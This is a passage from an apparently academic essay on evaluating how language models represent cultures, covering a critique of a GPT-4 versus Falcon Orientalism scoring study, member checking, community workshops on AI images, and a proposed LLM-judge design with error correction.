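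An acknowledgement of diversity isn't flagged as Said-washing if it affects the explanation. "The region is very diverse, but its governments generally depend on oil" would be flagged, because the first half changes nothing in the second. "Oil lets Kuwait's government do without an income tax, but Jordan's has to collect one" would not, because it uses a difference between the two countries to explain their tax policies. This distinction may be the most useful idea in the paper, since a test that simply rewarded mentions of diversity would score the first sentence higher.

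The 87.9% rate is harder to interpret. Someone asked to compare Middle Eastern and Western societies can hardly avoid generalizing, and a careful person would add a caveat first. The rate is also measured per conversation, so a model has many chances to trigger the flag across four long answers. Shahid suggests that Falcon's rate is lower because a more Orientalist model has less need for disclaimers, but by that reasoning both a high rate and a low one count against a model.

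Shahid also examined how the models responded when a question challenged their framing. Claude found a real challenge in 125 of GPT-4's conversations. GPT-4 revised its framework in 24 of them, but more often it added caveats and kept the same framework. Claude found a real challenge in only 16 of Falcon's conversations, too few for a comparison.

### Two conversations with opposite rankings

The prompt in conversation 77 was about what people simplify when they generalize about a region, whose experience disappears, and whether this happens equally to "Middle Eastern and Western societies". GPT-4's answer gave Eurocentric perspectives as one cause, listed Kurds, Yazidis, Bahá'ís and Berbers among those whose experience disappears, and described the simplification as often unequal. It scored 0 on all seven dimensions. Falcon's answer, which scored 2.71, listed themes such as "Conflict Focus"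 without identifying them as stereotypes, and mostly defended the idea of a clash of civilizations.

Shahid also marks Falcon down for treating "Middle Eastern societies" and "Western societies" as single units, but those units came from the question. The question also comes close to naming Said's theory, so GPT-4's perfect score is good evidence that it can explain the theory, but not that it would apply it unprompted when describing an election in Iraq.

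The ranking reversed in conversation 27, where the prompt asked how people frame citizens' contributions to political debate in the two settings. GPT-4 described Middle Eastern participation as "restricted", "state-controlled" and "closely monitored", with Western democracy as the unstated standard. It received the maximum score on agency, epistemic center and legitimacy, and 2.57 overall. Falcon, which scored 0.43, described citizens who work strategically within constraints, resist perceived threats from abroad, and draw on religion and national sovereignty.

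Several governments in the region monitor political debate closely, so GPT-4's description may often be accurate, but none of the seven dimensions measures accuracy. A government that calls its critics foreign agents might also approve of Falcon's answer.

### Whether building a model in the region helps

Several governments are paying for national or regional models, partly in the hope that they will represent their societies better. Falcon's higher score doesn't support that hope, but it can't refute it either, because GPT-4 is a far larger model. Small models tend to write flatter prose with fewer qualifications, which the rubric penalises. Shahid acknowledges this and proposes running a Western model of about Falcon's size, such as Mistral-7B, through the same procedure. If it scored close to Falcon, size would be the likely explanation, whereas a score close to GPT-4's would make Falcon's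 origin a more plausible one.

The comparison has another flaw, which Shahid doesn't mention. Shahid describes Falcon3-7B as trained with substantial Arabic content, but the developer's model card, Technology Innovation Institute's *Falcon3-7B-Instruct* (2024), lists its languages as English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues at the institute write in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* (2025) that the model "was not originally exposed to Arabic data during its pretraining". The study therefore can't show whether Arabic training helps, or support Shahid's suggestion that such training explains Falcon's slightly better score on legitimacy.

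Boussaha and colleagues then trained the model further on roughly 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 40% of them Arabic, to make Falcon-Arabic. It has the same developer as the original Falcon and is almost exactly the same size, so comparing the two models' answers would be a much better test of what Arabic text contributes.

Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) provide better-controlled evidence from India in *Fluent but Foreign*. They matched some models by size and compared several Indian models with the global models they were built from. Six models built for India matched Indian values no better than six global ones did. Under ordinary prompting, every Indian model matched those values less closely than the average American survey respondent did. However, most of the tests concerned survey answers and cultural knowledge, so a regional model could still differ from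 a global one in how it explains events.

### One scorer and no texts for comparison

For each dimension, Claude had to cite passages and write 150 to 300 words of reasoning, so other researchers can check its decisions. But Shahid, the paper's only author, developed the rubrics by scoring 20 pilot conversations alongside Claude and revising the wording until the two informally agreed. Claude therefore probably scores roughly as Shahid would. It is unknown whether an Iraqi historian or a second postcolonial scholar would give the same scores, because the study had no independent human coders and calculated no kappa. Shahid calls this a primary limitation.

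The published figures give some reason to suspect noise. The average gap between the models is 0.451, which Shahid reports as 0.68 standard deviations of the differences on individual prompts. That standard deviation is therefore about 0.66. Together with the standard deviations of GPT-4's scores (0.545) and Falcon's (0.485), it implies a correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt:

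$$r = \frac{0.545^2 + 0.485^2 - 0.66^2}{2 \times 0.545 \times 0.485} \approx 0.2$$

The correlation is lower than one might expect, since a prompt that draws cultural explanations from one model should often draw them from the other too. The models may really react differently. Their conversations also diverged after the first answer, because another language model wrote the follow-ups in response to what each had said. Unreliable scoring would also lower the correlation, and having Claude score each conversation several times would be an easy way to check for it.

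Shahid considers whether Claude, an American model, might favour another Western model, and mistakenly argues that the results suggest the opposite because GPT-4 scored better than Falcon. Lower scores are better, so favouritism towards GPT-4 would produce the result that Shahid found.

Like InsideOut and FRANZ, the study includes no texts written by members of the cultures being described. Without scores for texts such as Egyptian newspaper columns or Lebanese textbooks, we can't judge whether GPT-4's score of 1.73 is high.

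### Whether a local writer would score as Orientalist

A Jordanian political scientist might explain, in English, that turnout is low because of the electoral law, unemployment and police surveillance of activists. She would do well on intelligibility asymmetry because her explanation is institutional. But she uses standard concepts without tracing their origins, which would raise her score on epistemic center, and her remark about surveillance could count against her on agency and legitimacy, as similar remarks did against GPT-4.

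Said's own writing might not score zero on the MECSS. In his 2003 preface to *Orientalism*, he wrote that Arab governments, unable to influance American policy, turn their energies to repressing their own populations, and that critical thinking in Arab and Muslim countries had "simply dropped out of sight". Al-'Azm wrote that religion means everything to Moroccan peasants in a way that American farmers could not understand, and that the unseen world had once been just as real to Europeans. He was arguing that such differences are historical and can change, but he also places Morocco where Europe used to be, which the score penalises as temporal asymmetry. If writers from the region regularly score as high as GPT-4, the MECSS measures departures from a certain academic style more than it measures an outsider's standpoint.

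The rubric may also be an imposed etic. Shahid concedes that it rests on Anglo-American postcolonial theory, and that instruments from Arabic, Persian or Turkish traditions might give different results. This concedes slightly too much, since the theory owes a good deal to people from outside the West, including Said, Frantz Fanon from Martinique and Dipesh Chakrabarty from India. Said also defended critics of Orientalism who used "Western" tools such as Marxism, because their aim was to overcome the idea that Arabs and Westerners have separate truths. His defence applies equally well to the rubric and to the Jordanian political scientist.

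Some of the scholars Said attacked insisted that Western concepts don't fit the East. Al-'Azm quotes the British Orientalist H. A. R. Gibb, who called applying the mechanics of Western political institutions to Arab situations "pure Walt Disney". The historian Bernard Lewis said that describing Muslim politics as left-wing or right-wing was like having a baseball correspondent report on a cricket match. A model could lower its epistemic center score by calling political science a Western tradition and explaining Arab elections through Islamic concepts instead. Its explanation would then resemble Gibb's view, and its score for intelligibility asymmetry would rise if it still explained American elections through institutions.

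## Asking members of the culture: member checking and community workshops

Shahid's rubric doesn't measure whether Jordanians would accept GPT-4's account of Jordanian politics, so someone has to ask them. Qualitative researchers have long done something similar, called member checking, and still disagree about how much weight to give the answers. Researchers studying AI-generated images have since held workshops in which people from the places shown discuss what looks wrong. These discussions reveal faults that a rating would probably miss, but they also show that members of the same culture want different things from a description of it.

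### Returning the findings

In a 1985 book, the education researchers Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba popularised member checking, which means taking a provisional report back to the people who supplied the information. Qualitative researchers were trying at the time to get their work recognised as rigorous. The same person often conducts the interviews and interprets them, so one set of preconceptions can shape both, and Lincoln and Guba proposed member checking as a remedy. Koelsch (2013) explains in *Reconceptualizing the Member Check Interview* that they valued it because many qualitative projects start by trying to understand how participants see the world, and participants can say whether the researcher has succeeded.

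The standing of member checking is unsettled. *Rethinking Member Checking* (2026) describes it as the "gold standard" of qualitative research, while *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness* (Lane and Bourdo, 2026) finds that most books on qualitative methods mention it in passing, if at all.

Researchers can learn different things depending on what they return to participants. The simplest option is the interview transcript. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) point out in *Member checking* that checking a transcript can confirm the wording but not the analysis, which comes later. Some participants also dislike seeing their speech in print.

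A researcher can instead take an interpretation back to the participant and discuss it. This can reveal a misunderstanding, though people may find it hard to contradict a researcher in person.

The third option is a group discussion. *Conducting member checking within a qualitative case study on health-related behaviours* (2024) describes meetings held in three Madrid neighbourhoods of different socioeconomic status. In a group, people can compare their experiences, but a lone dissenter may keep quiet. Some participants may also not attend. Birt and colleagues mention a study of seven people with brain injuries in which two missed the group discussion, and the published paper does not identify which two.

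### Synthesised Member Checking

Birt and colleagues wanted a method that would work with larger samples. In Synthesised Member Checking, every participant receives a summary of what the whole group said. It has five steps:

1. Write a summary of the themes in everyday language, with anonymous quotations and space for comments.
2. Check with someone who knows the participants' circumstances that contacting them is unlikely to cause harm.
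3. Send the summary and ask whether it matches the person's experience, and whether they want to change or add anything.
4. Record who replied and how fully, and add their comments to the data.
5. Compare the comments with the existing themes, and report any that contradict them.

They used it in a study of 63 people recently diagnosed with melanoma, a serious skin cancer. The study was about how these people had interpreted changes in their skin and when they had sought help. On one page of the four-page summary, for example, the researchers reported that people rarely noticed their moles until something changed, and quoted a patient who called them "part of the furniture".

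Specialist nurses reported that two of the patients had died and seven were too ill to receive the summary, and they were unsure of the addresses of another four. Of the 50 people who were sent the summary, 28 (56%) returned it, and younger people were less likely to reply. Sixteen wrote substantial comments, eight wrote very little and four wrote nothing, so only about a quarter of the original 63 commented in any depth.

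Most respondents agreed with the summary. One statement was that people sometimes think a skin change is not serious enough to see a doctor about. One person answered "not in my case". Another also said no, but added that the rushed atmosphere at the surgery discouraged visits. Birt and colleagues took the second answer as support for their finding that health services affect when people seek help. This interpretation is reasonable, but it shows how easily a researcher can treat a "no" as confirmation. Their guidance recommends open questions, yet the sample page has a statement followed by "Do you agree?", which makes it easy to say yes.

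### Objections and replies

Participants may agree out of politeness. Smith and McGannon (2018), in *Developing Rigor in Qualitative Research*, warn that people may skim a long report or defer to the researcher as the expert. They write that it is almost impossible to find a paper in their own field, sport and exercise psychology, that reports any disagreement. Koelsch retells a case from the sociologist Michael Bloor in which a participant enthusiastically endorsed an interpretation. Further questions showed that the participant had missed the main argument and was agreeing with a very minor point.

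Birt and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling patients that the results were provisional and could change in response to their comments. Smith and McGannon reply that a researcher can never be certain a participant isn't deferring. But few methods offer certainty, and the content of a reply is useful evidence. Someone who writes about the rushed surgery has clearly read the page, whereas a bare "I agree" shows very little, which is a good reason to report substantial comments separately from ticks.

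People also change between the interview and the check. Kira, a student in one of Koelsch's earlier studies, read her words about a year later and could not remember saying them. She didn't accuse Koelsch of misquoting her, but she no longer recognised the voice as hers. Koelsch says researchers should expect people to change, partly because taking part in a study can change them. In her next study, Koelsch still asked participants whether her account was accurate, but concentrated on how they reacted to it. That makes sense for research on personal experience, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to know what Kira thought at the time.

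A participant may also reject a sound interpretation. Smith and McGannon imagine someone who disputes a researcher's criticism of an obesity policy because they helped to write it and their job depends on it. Harris's farmers had a similar reason to reject his account of the calves. The methodologist Janice Morse concluded in 2015 that researchers should not use member checking to validate their results. As Lane and Bourdo summarise her reasoning, disagreement puts the researcher in an awkward position with no clear way out, and the researcher's training must take precedence over the participant's opinion on matters of analysis.

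Lane and Bourdo answer that Morse considers only method and overlooks ethics, since people may deserve a chance to object to what a researcher writes about them. They draw on Lane's study of a school where Bourdo was the principal. His report described teachers who found her leadership intimidating. She told him that parts of it were hard to relive, corrected some minor errors, and agreed that the findings were accurate. They recommend that researchers revise a text when this makes it both more accurate and fairer to the participant, but refuse changes that would make it less accurate. Bourdo later co-wrote the article, so she is not a typical participant, but the case shows that people can accept an unflattering account.

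Member checking can also create work for participants and cause them embarrassment or pain (Motulsky, 2021, cited by Lane and Bourdo). Lane's summaries of single interviews were usually more than 20 pages long, and he seldom heard back from the teachers. A four-page summary and a nurse's advice about whom to contact reduce the burden, but a shorter summary also gives participants less to check.

Smith and McGannon's deepest objection is that member checking has no neutral standard to check against. It is supposed to separate trustworthy interpretations from untrustworthy ones by comparing them with reality, but the researcher and the participant both see that reality through their own assumptions. Lincoln and Guba themselves later gave up the idea that a method could provide a neutral standard. Smith and McGannon also cite a 2017 review by Thomas, which found no evidence that routine member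 checks make research more credible.

They would replace checks with "member reflections", conversations in which the researcher and participant explore their differences without having to decide who is right. *From member checking to collaborative reflection* (2024) goes further and presents such conversations as a possible step towards producing research together.

The philosophical argument seems too broad, because a person with a point of view can still correct a mistake. If an article reports that a family fasts on Tuesdays and the family says it's Thursdays, the researcher has learned something. The argument is more convincing about interpretations, such as whether the fast is mainly about God or about pleasing a grandmother. Members of the same family may give different answers, and a researcher can do no better than report them all.

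### When a model wrote the text

The melanoma patients could say whether the researchers had understood them because they had already given the researchers their own accounts. A woman who reads a model's description of weddings in her town has given the model no information, so she can judge only whether she recognises the description. If she rejects it, the researcher has to ask why, because she may mean that it is false, that it fits the next town better, or that it is true but she would prefer outsiders not to hear it.

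Some of the usual objections to member checking are weaker when a language model wrote the text. Members are not checking an account of an old interview that they may have forgotten. They also have less reason to be polite than if the text came from a researcher who had spent months with them. But they may still want to please whoever runs the session, and they may look harder for faults if they know a machine wrote the text. Keeping the authorship of each text secret until the end would reduce both problems.

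A model's mistakes are also harder to trace than an ethnographer's. An ethnographer who gets a custom wrong can check her notes to see who described it. A model's sentence may draw on a travel blog, a government website and a novel, and combine customs that no single family follows together. The model may also describe different customs when asked again, so members' approval of one answer doesn't cover later ones.

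No one has to act on the members' objections, either. Birt and colleagues planned to return to their data if patients didn't recognise the results. A researcher who tests a commercial model can report that members rejected its description, but only the company can retrain the model, and it has no duty to do so. Correcting that one description would not change what the model tells the next user. The most useful comments therefore identify a fault that researchers can look for in other answers, such as explaining rituals without mentioning who does the cooking.

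### The outsider's gaze in images

The closest applied studies concern generated images. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues recruited 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. Between sessions, participants suggested prompts, and the researchers ran them through four image models to produce pictures for the group to discuss.

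An Indian participant said the results felt like "tourist's photos". A Pakistani participant who prompted for people spending their day in Peshawar got a picture of a dusty street with a few rickshaws, and would have preferred the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. Another participant objected that showing Muslim cities mainly through their mosques made it seem that people there had no life outside religion. The participants wanted pictures that did not reduce a city to its poverty or its religion. Such pictures could still show heritage as well as ordinary life, since a guidebook might also recommend the woodwork.

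Sometimes the outsider's view came from another group within South Asia. One prompt asked for a Dalit family, from the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy, celebrating Diwali at home. A Dalit academic noticed that the pictures showed an upper-caste celebration. She and other participants from oppressed castes described demeaning images of Dalits in detail, while the other participants did not point them out. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis noticed that pictures of "South Asia" looked Indian, and the Indian groups raised this less forcefully. These cases illustrate Merton's point that a person can be an insider and an outsider at once, so a panel of upper-caste Indians might have approved the Diwali pictures.

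The participants had to know English, and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, some of whom may already have known the theory of the Western gaze. The image models are also old now. The study is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask people than for judging how current models perform.

### Thick evaluations

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) examined how people judge the way AI represents cultures. The title alludes to Geertz's contrast between thin and thick description, which he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, someone describing a wink thinly would report only that one eye closed. Qadri and colleagues think most tests of cultural representation are thin, because researchers count objects or collect scores without asking what a picture means to the people it shows.

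The 37 participants came from Sri Lanka (11), Pakistan (11) and India (15). They first wrote prompts about their own lives, such as one describing a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Each then commented on whether the resulting pictures were good representations. The researchers deliberately left "good" undefined. Afterwards, participants joined a workshop of about four hours, where they compared judgements and tried new prompts.

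Some participants volunteered a score, but the researchers did not collect ratings systematically, so the study can't show how many faults a rating scale would have missed. It does show that a model developer could not learn what to fix from a score alone. In a Sri Lankan workshop, a participant gave a New Year picture two out of five. The children were dressed normally for Sri Lanka, but the mother looked European and another child, apparently a boy, seemed to be wearing a sari. Someone else noticed Tamil clothing, lanterns that looked Chinese, and the lack of any symbol of the Sinhalese New Year.

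Other faults appear only when people see several pictures together. A Pakistani man with a small beard, sitting near a man with none, said, "Everyone has beards in these photos." Nobody could reasonably mark down a single picture for showing a bearded Pakistani. Sri Lankans noticed that post offices, railway stations and beaches never appeared, although no single picture needed to include them.

Participants also used knowledge that they sometimes found hard to put into words. One knew that women go to the Press Club to protest, and thought the women in the picture looked ready for a picnic because they were wearing jewellery. But when the researchers asked why a picture was wrong, people sometimes said only that it had a certain "vibe". A scoring guide written in advance would probably leave out this kind of knowledge, and an LLM judge that follows the guide might miss it too.

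Workshop participants disagreed about what good representation looks like. In Pakistan, one participant asked whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins" by removing the electricity poles. Another thought ambassadors would want that, but said "we want to have stray cats". Participants also argued about pictures of women in traditional clothes. One, labelled PK-7, thought the pictures should represent the culture rather than a small minority of women, while PK-11 objected that the pictures all showed the same kind of woman and suggested that one in four could look modern.

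PK-7 didn't expect to see a crop top in a picture of a bazaar, "even though that is very me". People can accept a description as typical of their society without seeing themselves in it, and a question such as "Is this accurate?" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of recognition.

Some disagreements came only from gaps in knowledge. When the Pakistani group discussed Nauroz, the new year festival, a participant from Skardu in the north described ten days of celebrations with contests to see whose egg breaks first. Another knew it for music and sports, and participant PK-7 had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Discussion resolves such differences quickly because people learn that the custom varies, but it can't resolve the argument about stray cats, where people disagree about what a picture should be for.

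Workshops are slow. When 37 people each spend four hours in discussion, the total is 148 person-hours before anyone transcribes or translates what they said, so a company could hardly repeat the exercise for every new model. Qadri and colleagues want thick evaluation to complement thin evaluation. A simple check can show whether a picture of Colombo's Lotus Tower has the right shape, but judging what a beard or a headscarf means takes members of the culture.

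### From images to text

Qadri and colleagues leave open how a thick evaluation of text should work. They group the faults that participants noticed into five kinds, all of which seem to have equivalents in writing. The table gives invented examples from descriptions of Ganesh Chaturthi, a Hindu festival in which families and neighbourhoods install a clay idol of the elephant-headed god Ganesha and immerse it in water up to ten days later.

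| Kind of fault | Example from the images | Similar fault in a text |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A Lotus Tower of the wrong shape | "The festival honours the goddess Lakshmi." |
| Missingness | No beaches in pictures of Sri Lanka | Five descriptions that never mention food |
| Lack of specificity | A generic northern Indian sari | "Across India, vast crowds fill the streets." |
| Incoherence | People boating at a Sikh temple where nobody does | "After the immersion, the family prays to the idol at home." |
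| Wrong connotation | Pictures that make Pakistan look 200 years behind | "Even in the age of smartphones, locals cling to the old ways." |

Other lessons carry over without much change. Researchers should recruit people from different parts of a society, let them comment alone before they talk as a group, and show them several outputs at once.

But text differs from images in ways that affect the questions. A picture of a woman has to show her in particular clothes, whereas a text can leave them out or say that some women wear saris and others jeans. A writer can therefore avoid some stereotypes by being vague, and members may find nothing to correct even if the description is uninformative. Text also has a voice, which shows in whether it calls people "we" or explains what a modak is (a sweet dumpling that people offer to Ganesha). Pictures have no equivalent, so the workshops offer little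 guidance on judging voice. Text can also give reasons for a custom, so researchers can ask members directly whether those reasons are their own.

### Checking a description of Ganesh Chaturthi

Suppose a researcher wants to check how a model describes this festival in Dadar, a neighbourhood of Mumbai. "Indians" would be too broad a group to ask, because celebrations vary within India. One Indian workshop participant contrasted Mumbai's massive celebrations with smaller ones in Bangalore and quiet ones at home.

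Someone who knows the area recruits twelve residents and pays them for their time. Four have an idol at home, three volunteer for the committees that put up the large public idols, and two earn money from the festival by making idols or selling sweets. The other three do not celebrate it but live with the drums and closed roads. They can judge the description of the streets but not of the prayers, so the researcher keeps their answers separate. The twelve should also differ in caste, age and income, because some participants noticed things in the Diwali pictures that others did not.

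The participants read five texts of about 150 words each, short enough to discourage skimming. The model writes four, each in a new conversation, and a Dadar resident outside the group writes the fifth. All five texts follow the same instruction to tell someone moving to Dadar from another part of Mumbai what the festival is like there. This reader already knows who Ganesha is, so a text that explains who he is sounds like an outsider's. The texts are written directly in Marathi, the main local language, because translation might change the voice. The researcher doesn't reveal who wrote each text, and adds an obvious mistake to one of the model's to find out who is reading carefully.

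Participants first work alone. For each text, they answer three questions:

- Which sentences are wrong, or are things you wouldn't say to a new neighbour, and why?
- Do you recognise your own festival here? If not, whose is it?
- Does the writer seem to live in Dadar? What makes you think so?

After reading the last text, participants identify what appears in all five texts and what is missing from all of them. If they object to the resident's text as often as to the model's, the objections may reflect ordinary differences between households rather than a fault in the model.

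Two groups of six then discuss the sentences they disagreed on. The moderator doesn't push for a consensus. Afterwards, each participant writes down privately whether they have changed their mind and why, since someone who conceded in the discussion may not have been persuaded.

The researcher records each comment next to the sentence it concerns, with the participant's connection to the festival and whether the comment came before or after the discussion. A simple count of objections would combine several different problems, as these invented examples show:

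| Sentence | Comment | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| "Families immerse the idol before the first prayer." | "You can't pray to it if it's in the sea." | Factual error |
| "Every household keeps the idol for ten days." | "Ours goes after a day and a half." | True of some households |
| "Modaks are sweet dumplings offered to Ganesha." | "Who in Dadar needs to be told that?" | Correct, but an outsider's voice |
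| "People take part to preserve their heritage." | "I go because my brother does the cooking." | Reason not shared by this participant |
| "Some idols pollute the water." | "Why bring that up?" | Unwelcome; check against other evidence |

The fifth comment is not a reason to delete the sentence, because members can object to something that is true. The second comment should not be discarded just because most of the others keep their idols for longer. The record has to preserve such disagreements first, and how to treat them statistically is a separate matter.

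Finally, the researcher sends all twelve participants a two-page summary of the results and asks, as in Synthesised Member Checking, whether it matches their experience and whether they want to change or add anything. This time, participants can also correct anything they said that the researcher misunderstood.

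## How to build a test that separates the two standpoints

Twelve residents of Dadar can find the faults in a handful of texts. But researchers need hundreds of texts to learn how often a model writes as an outsider and whether it does so more for some places than others, so they need an LLM judge. They still need residents to decide what the judge should look for and to measure how often it is wrong. The design below combines techniques from several studies, and its figures for Mumbai and Munich are invented.

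### Varying the culture, the language and the reader

A judge's labels are easier to interpret when the judge looks for only one thing. Pawar and colleagues, by contrast, asked FRANZ's annotators to consider pronouns, depth of knowledge and any Western narrative together. To test voice, for example, researchers could ask the judge about a single habit: "Does this text explain something that most adults in the neighbourhood already know?"

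A yes is ambiguous if the text might be for a foreigner, so the prompt has to name the reader. One prompt asks for 150 words about Ganesh Chaturthi in Dadar for someone moving there from another part of Mumbai. Another asks for the same text for a visitor from Canada. The researchers write matching prompts about Oktoberfest in Munich and run all of them in Marathi, German and English. Two festivals, two readers and three languages make 12 combinations. Averaged over the languages, the share of texts that explain what residents know might look like this:

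| Festival | Reader from the same city | Reader from Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Ganesh Chaturthi, Mumbai | 60% | 90% |
| Oktoberfest, Munich | 20% | 88% |

The model treats Canadians about equally in both cases. The difference between the two festivals appears only when the reader is local. If the prompts didn't name a reader, the result would depend on which reader the model defaulted to.

Naming the addressee can change the output a good deal. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, a 2025 study of English-to-Japanese translation, the largest single improvement came from a prompt that named the addressee and also gave the model the role of a bilingual business translator, so the study can't show how much naming the addressee contributed.

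The test should vary language separately from place, because a prompt's language can bring in cultural context of its own. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models drew on different cultural contexts when the same request for advice came in different languages. If every Mumbai prompt were in Marathi and every Munich prompt in German, nobody could tell whether a difference in the answers came from the place or the language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) avoids this by asking models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Combining languages and places this way produces some unlikely texts, such as a description of Oktoberfest in Marathi for a new neighbour in Munich, but the comparison needs them.

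A model may explain too much because it inferred the wrong background for the reader, or because it inferred the right one and didn't adapt its answer. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests for this difference. The model sees a conversation with clues to the user's country. It has to answer one question about where the user is from and another about a picture, which requires units that suit the user, such as Fahrenheit or Celsius. A model that names the right country but uses the wrong unit has inferred the context without applying it. The festival test could check for this too by hinting in some prompts at where the reader lives and asking the model afterwards where that is.

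### Texts by people whose origins are known

The judge should first label texts by people. Mumbai newspapers and foreign travel guides both cover Ganesh Chaturthi, but newspapers address residents and guides address visitors, so a comparison of just those two would confuse the writer with the reader again. Two rarer kinds of text fix this:

| Writer | For residents | For visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Mumbai | Local newspaper report | Resident's guide for tourists |
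| Lives abroad | Foreign student's piece for a neighbourhood newsletter | Foreign travel guide |

Residents label the same texts without knowing who wrote them. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives two scores. Sensitivity is the share of texts with a needless explanation that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of texts without one that it leaves alone. ("Needless" here means that a resident wouldn't need it.)

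Comparing the residents' labels with the writers' origins tests construct validity, which here means whether explaining is a sign of standpoint at all. Even a perfectly accurate judge wouldn't settle that. Explaining may not be a sign of standpoint in texts for visitors, because the Mumbai guide may explain as much as the foreign one. If the foreign student explains more than the newspaper does, the measure works for texts addressed to residents.

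Researchers need to know where the writers come from. *Learning from #Barcelona Instagram data what Locals and Tourists post* (2018) treats posts in English as tourists' and posts in Spanish or Catalan as locals'. The most common words in the English posts included "travel" and "architecture", while those in the Spanish and Catalan posts included "gracias" and "messi". These words fit the assumption, but visitors from Madrid also post in Spanish, and some residents of Barcelona post in English.

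A judge may also recognise a text's origin from the names in it. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), texts from different source languages became harder to tell apart after they were translated and their names masked, so some of their apparent cultural grounding had come from wording and names. The festival judge could label each text twice, once as written and once in translation with the names masked. A large fall in accuracy would suggest that the judge had relied on the original wording or names. Relying on them isn't always a fault, since a street's nickname can be evidence of local knowledge.

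People also find this task hard. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), 230 participants chatted with a partner and judged whether the partner was local. They were generally right about locals but often mistook non-locals for locals. They usually identified language models as non-local, citing vague descriptions of places and a lack of personal memories. Signs of local knowledge and emotional attachment best predicted an accurate judgement. Emotional attachment is a risky cue for an LLM judge, because FRANZ's results suggest that such a judge may already confuse warmth with membership.

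### How well models label cultural texts

Anthropologists tested seven models on a similar task in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026). The models looked for 121 features of rituals in 567 excerpts about 73 cultures. One expert had coded nearly all of the first 115 features, which range from whether the ritual is a funeral to how much psychological discomfort it involves. Pairs of coders had independently marked the other six, which all concern people acting in unison, such as singing together.

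The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported features that are really there) and recall (the share of features there that the model reports):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On the 115 features, the best model, DeepSeek V3.1, averaged 0.41, where 1 is a perfect score. The best models scored above 0.6 on concrete features, such as dancing or a ritual's purpose, but below 0.3 on those that need interpretation, such as psychological discomfort. A judge should therefore do better with "Does this text explain what a modak is?" than with "Does this text sound foreign?"

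Models also did better on features that people agreed about. The coders' kappa averaged 0.57 across the six features of acting in unison, ranging from 0.92 for singing to 0.25 for general movement. Goodall and colleagues conclude that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling for models. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on six features and on a direct comparison of the coders' kappa with the models' F1, which is a different measure.

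The kinds of error matter more for a standpoint test. The human coders reported absent features only 4% of the time but missed about half of those present. Most models instead reported too many features, especially in long texts. An increase of one standard deviation in log text length cut the odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature by 42%. If a model writes more about Dadar than about Munich, a judge may find more explanations in the Dadar text only because it is longer. This is partly why the prompts set a 150-word limit.

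Getting the same label from repeated runs of the judge doesn't show that the label is right. Goodall and colleagues ran four of the models, two of them very small, ten times each. When more than 90% of a model's runs agreed, the label was correct 81% of the time. But the features were absent in about 84% of cases, so always answering "absent" would have been right slightly more often. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports nearly perfect agreement, above 0.99, between five runs of a model on a different task, and warns that this consistency is not validity.

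Goodall and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and tested none newer than 2025. *JuICE* (2026) tests newer models on everyday texts. Its 44 annotators from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 model answers. Some errors were subtle. In one story, a character in Bangladesh went to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another described jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where it suggests funerals.

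The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51, and no judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Even 0.51 may be too high, because the benchmark also includes errors that earlier Gemini and GPT models found and people then confirmed, and the two highest-scoring judges were newer models from the same companies. The judges got better at detecting subtle errors when the prompt defined each type and gave examples, so the festival judge should get examples too, preferably ones that residents choose.

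The language of the text also affects the judge's verdicts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that when Fu and Liu gave five judges the same content in 25 languages, kappa across languages averaged only about 0.3. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists another study in which a judge had very low agreement with people in Marathi, the language of the Dadar texts. Judges do better on simple tasks. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), they only had to recognise whether a model had refused a request, and they usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time, though less often in Igbo. Researchers should therefore measure the judge's accuracy separately in each language.

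### Correcting the rates for the judge's errors

An imperfect judge can still give a usable estimate if its error rates are known. From here on, an "outsider" text is one that needlessly explains something to a local reader. If the true share of such texts is θ, the judge flags some of them correctly and some of the others by mistake, so the share it reports is

$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

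Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula for LLM judges. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 and it labels 20% of the Munich texts and 60% of the Mumbai texts outsider. Its specificity could be 0.9 for both cities, or lower for Mumbai:

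| Texts | Observed rate | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 20% | 0.9 | 14% |
| Mumbai, if the judge is as accurate as for Munich | 60% | 0.9 | 71% |
| Mumbai, if the judge raises more false alarms there | 60% | 0.6 | 50% |

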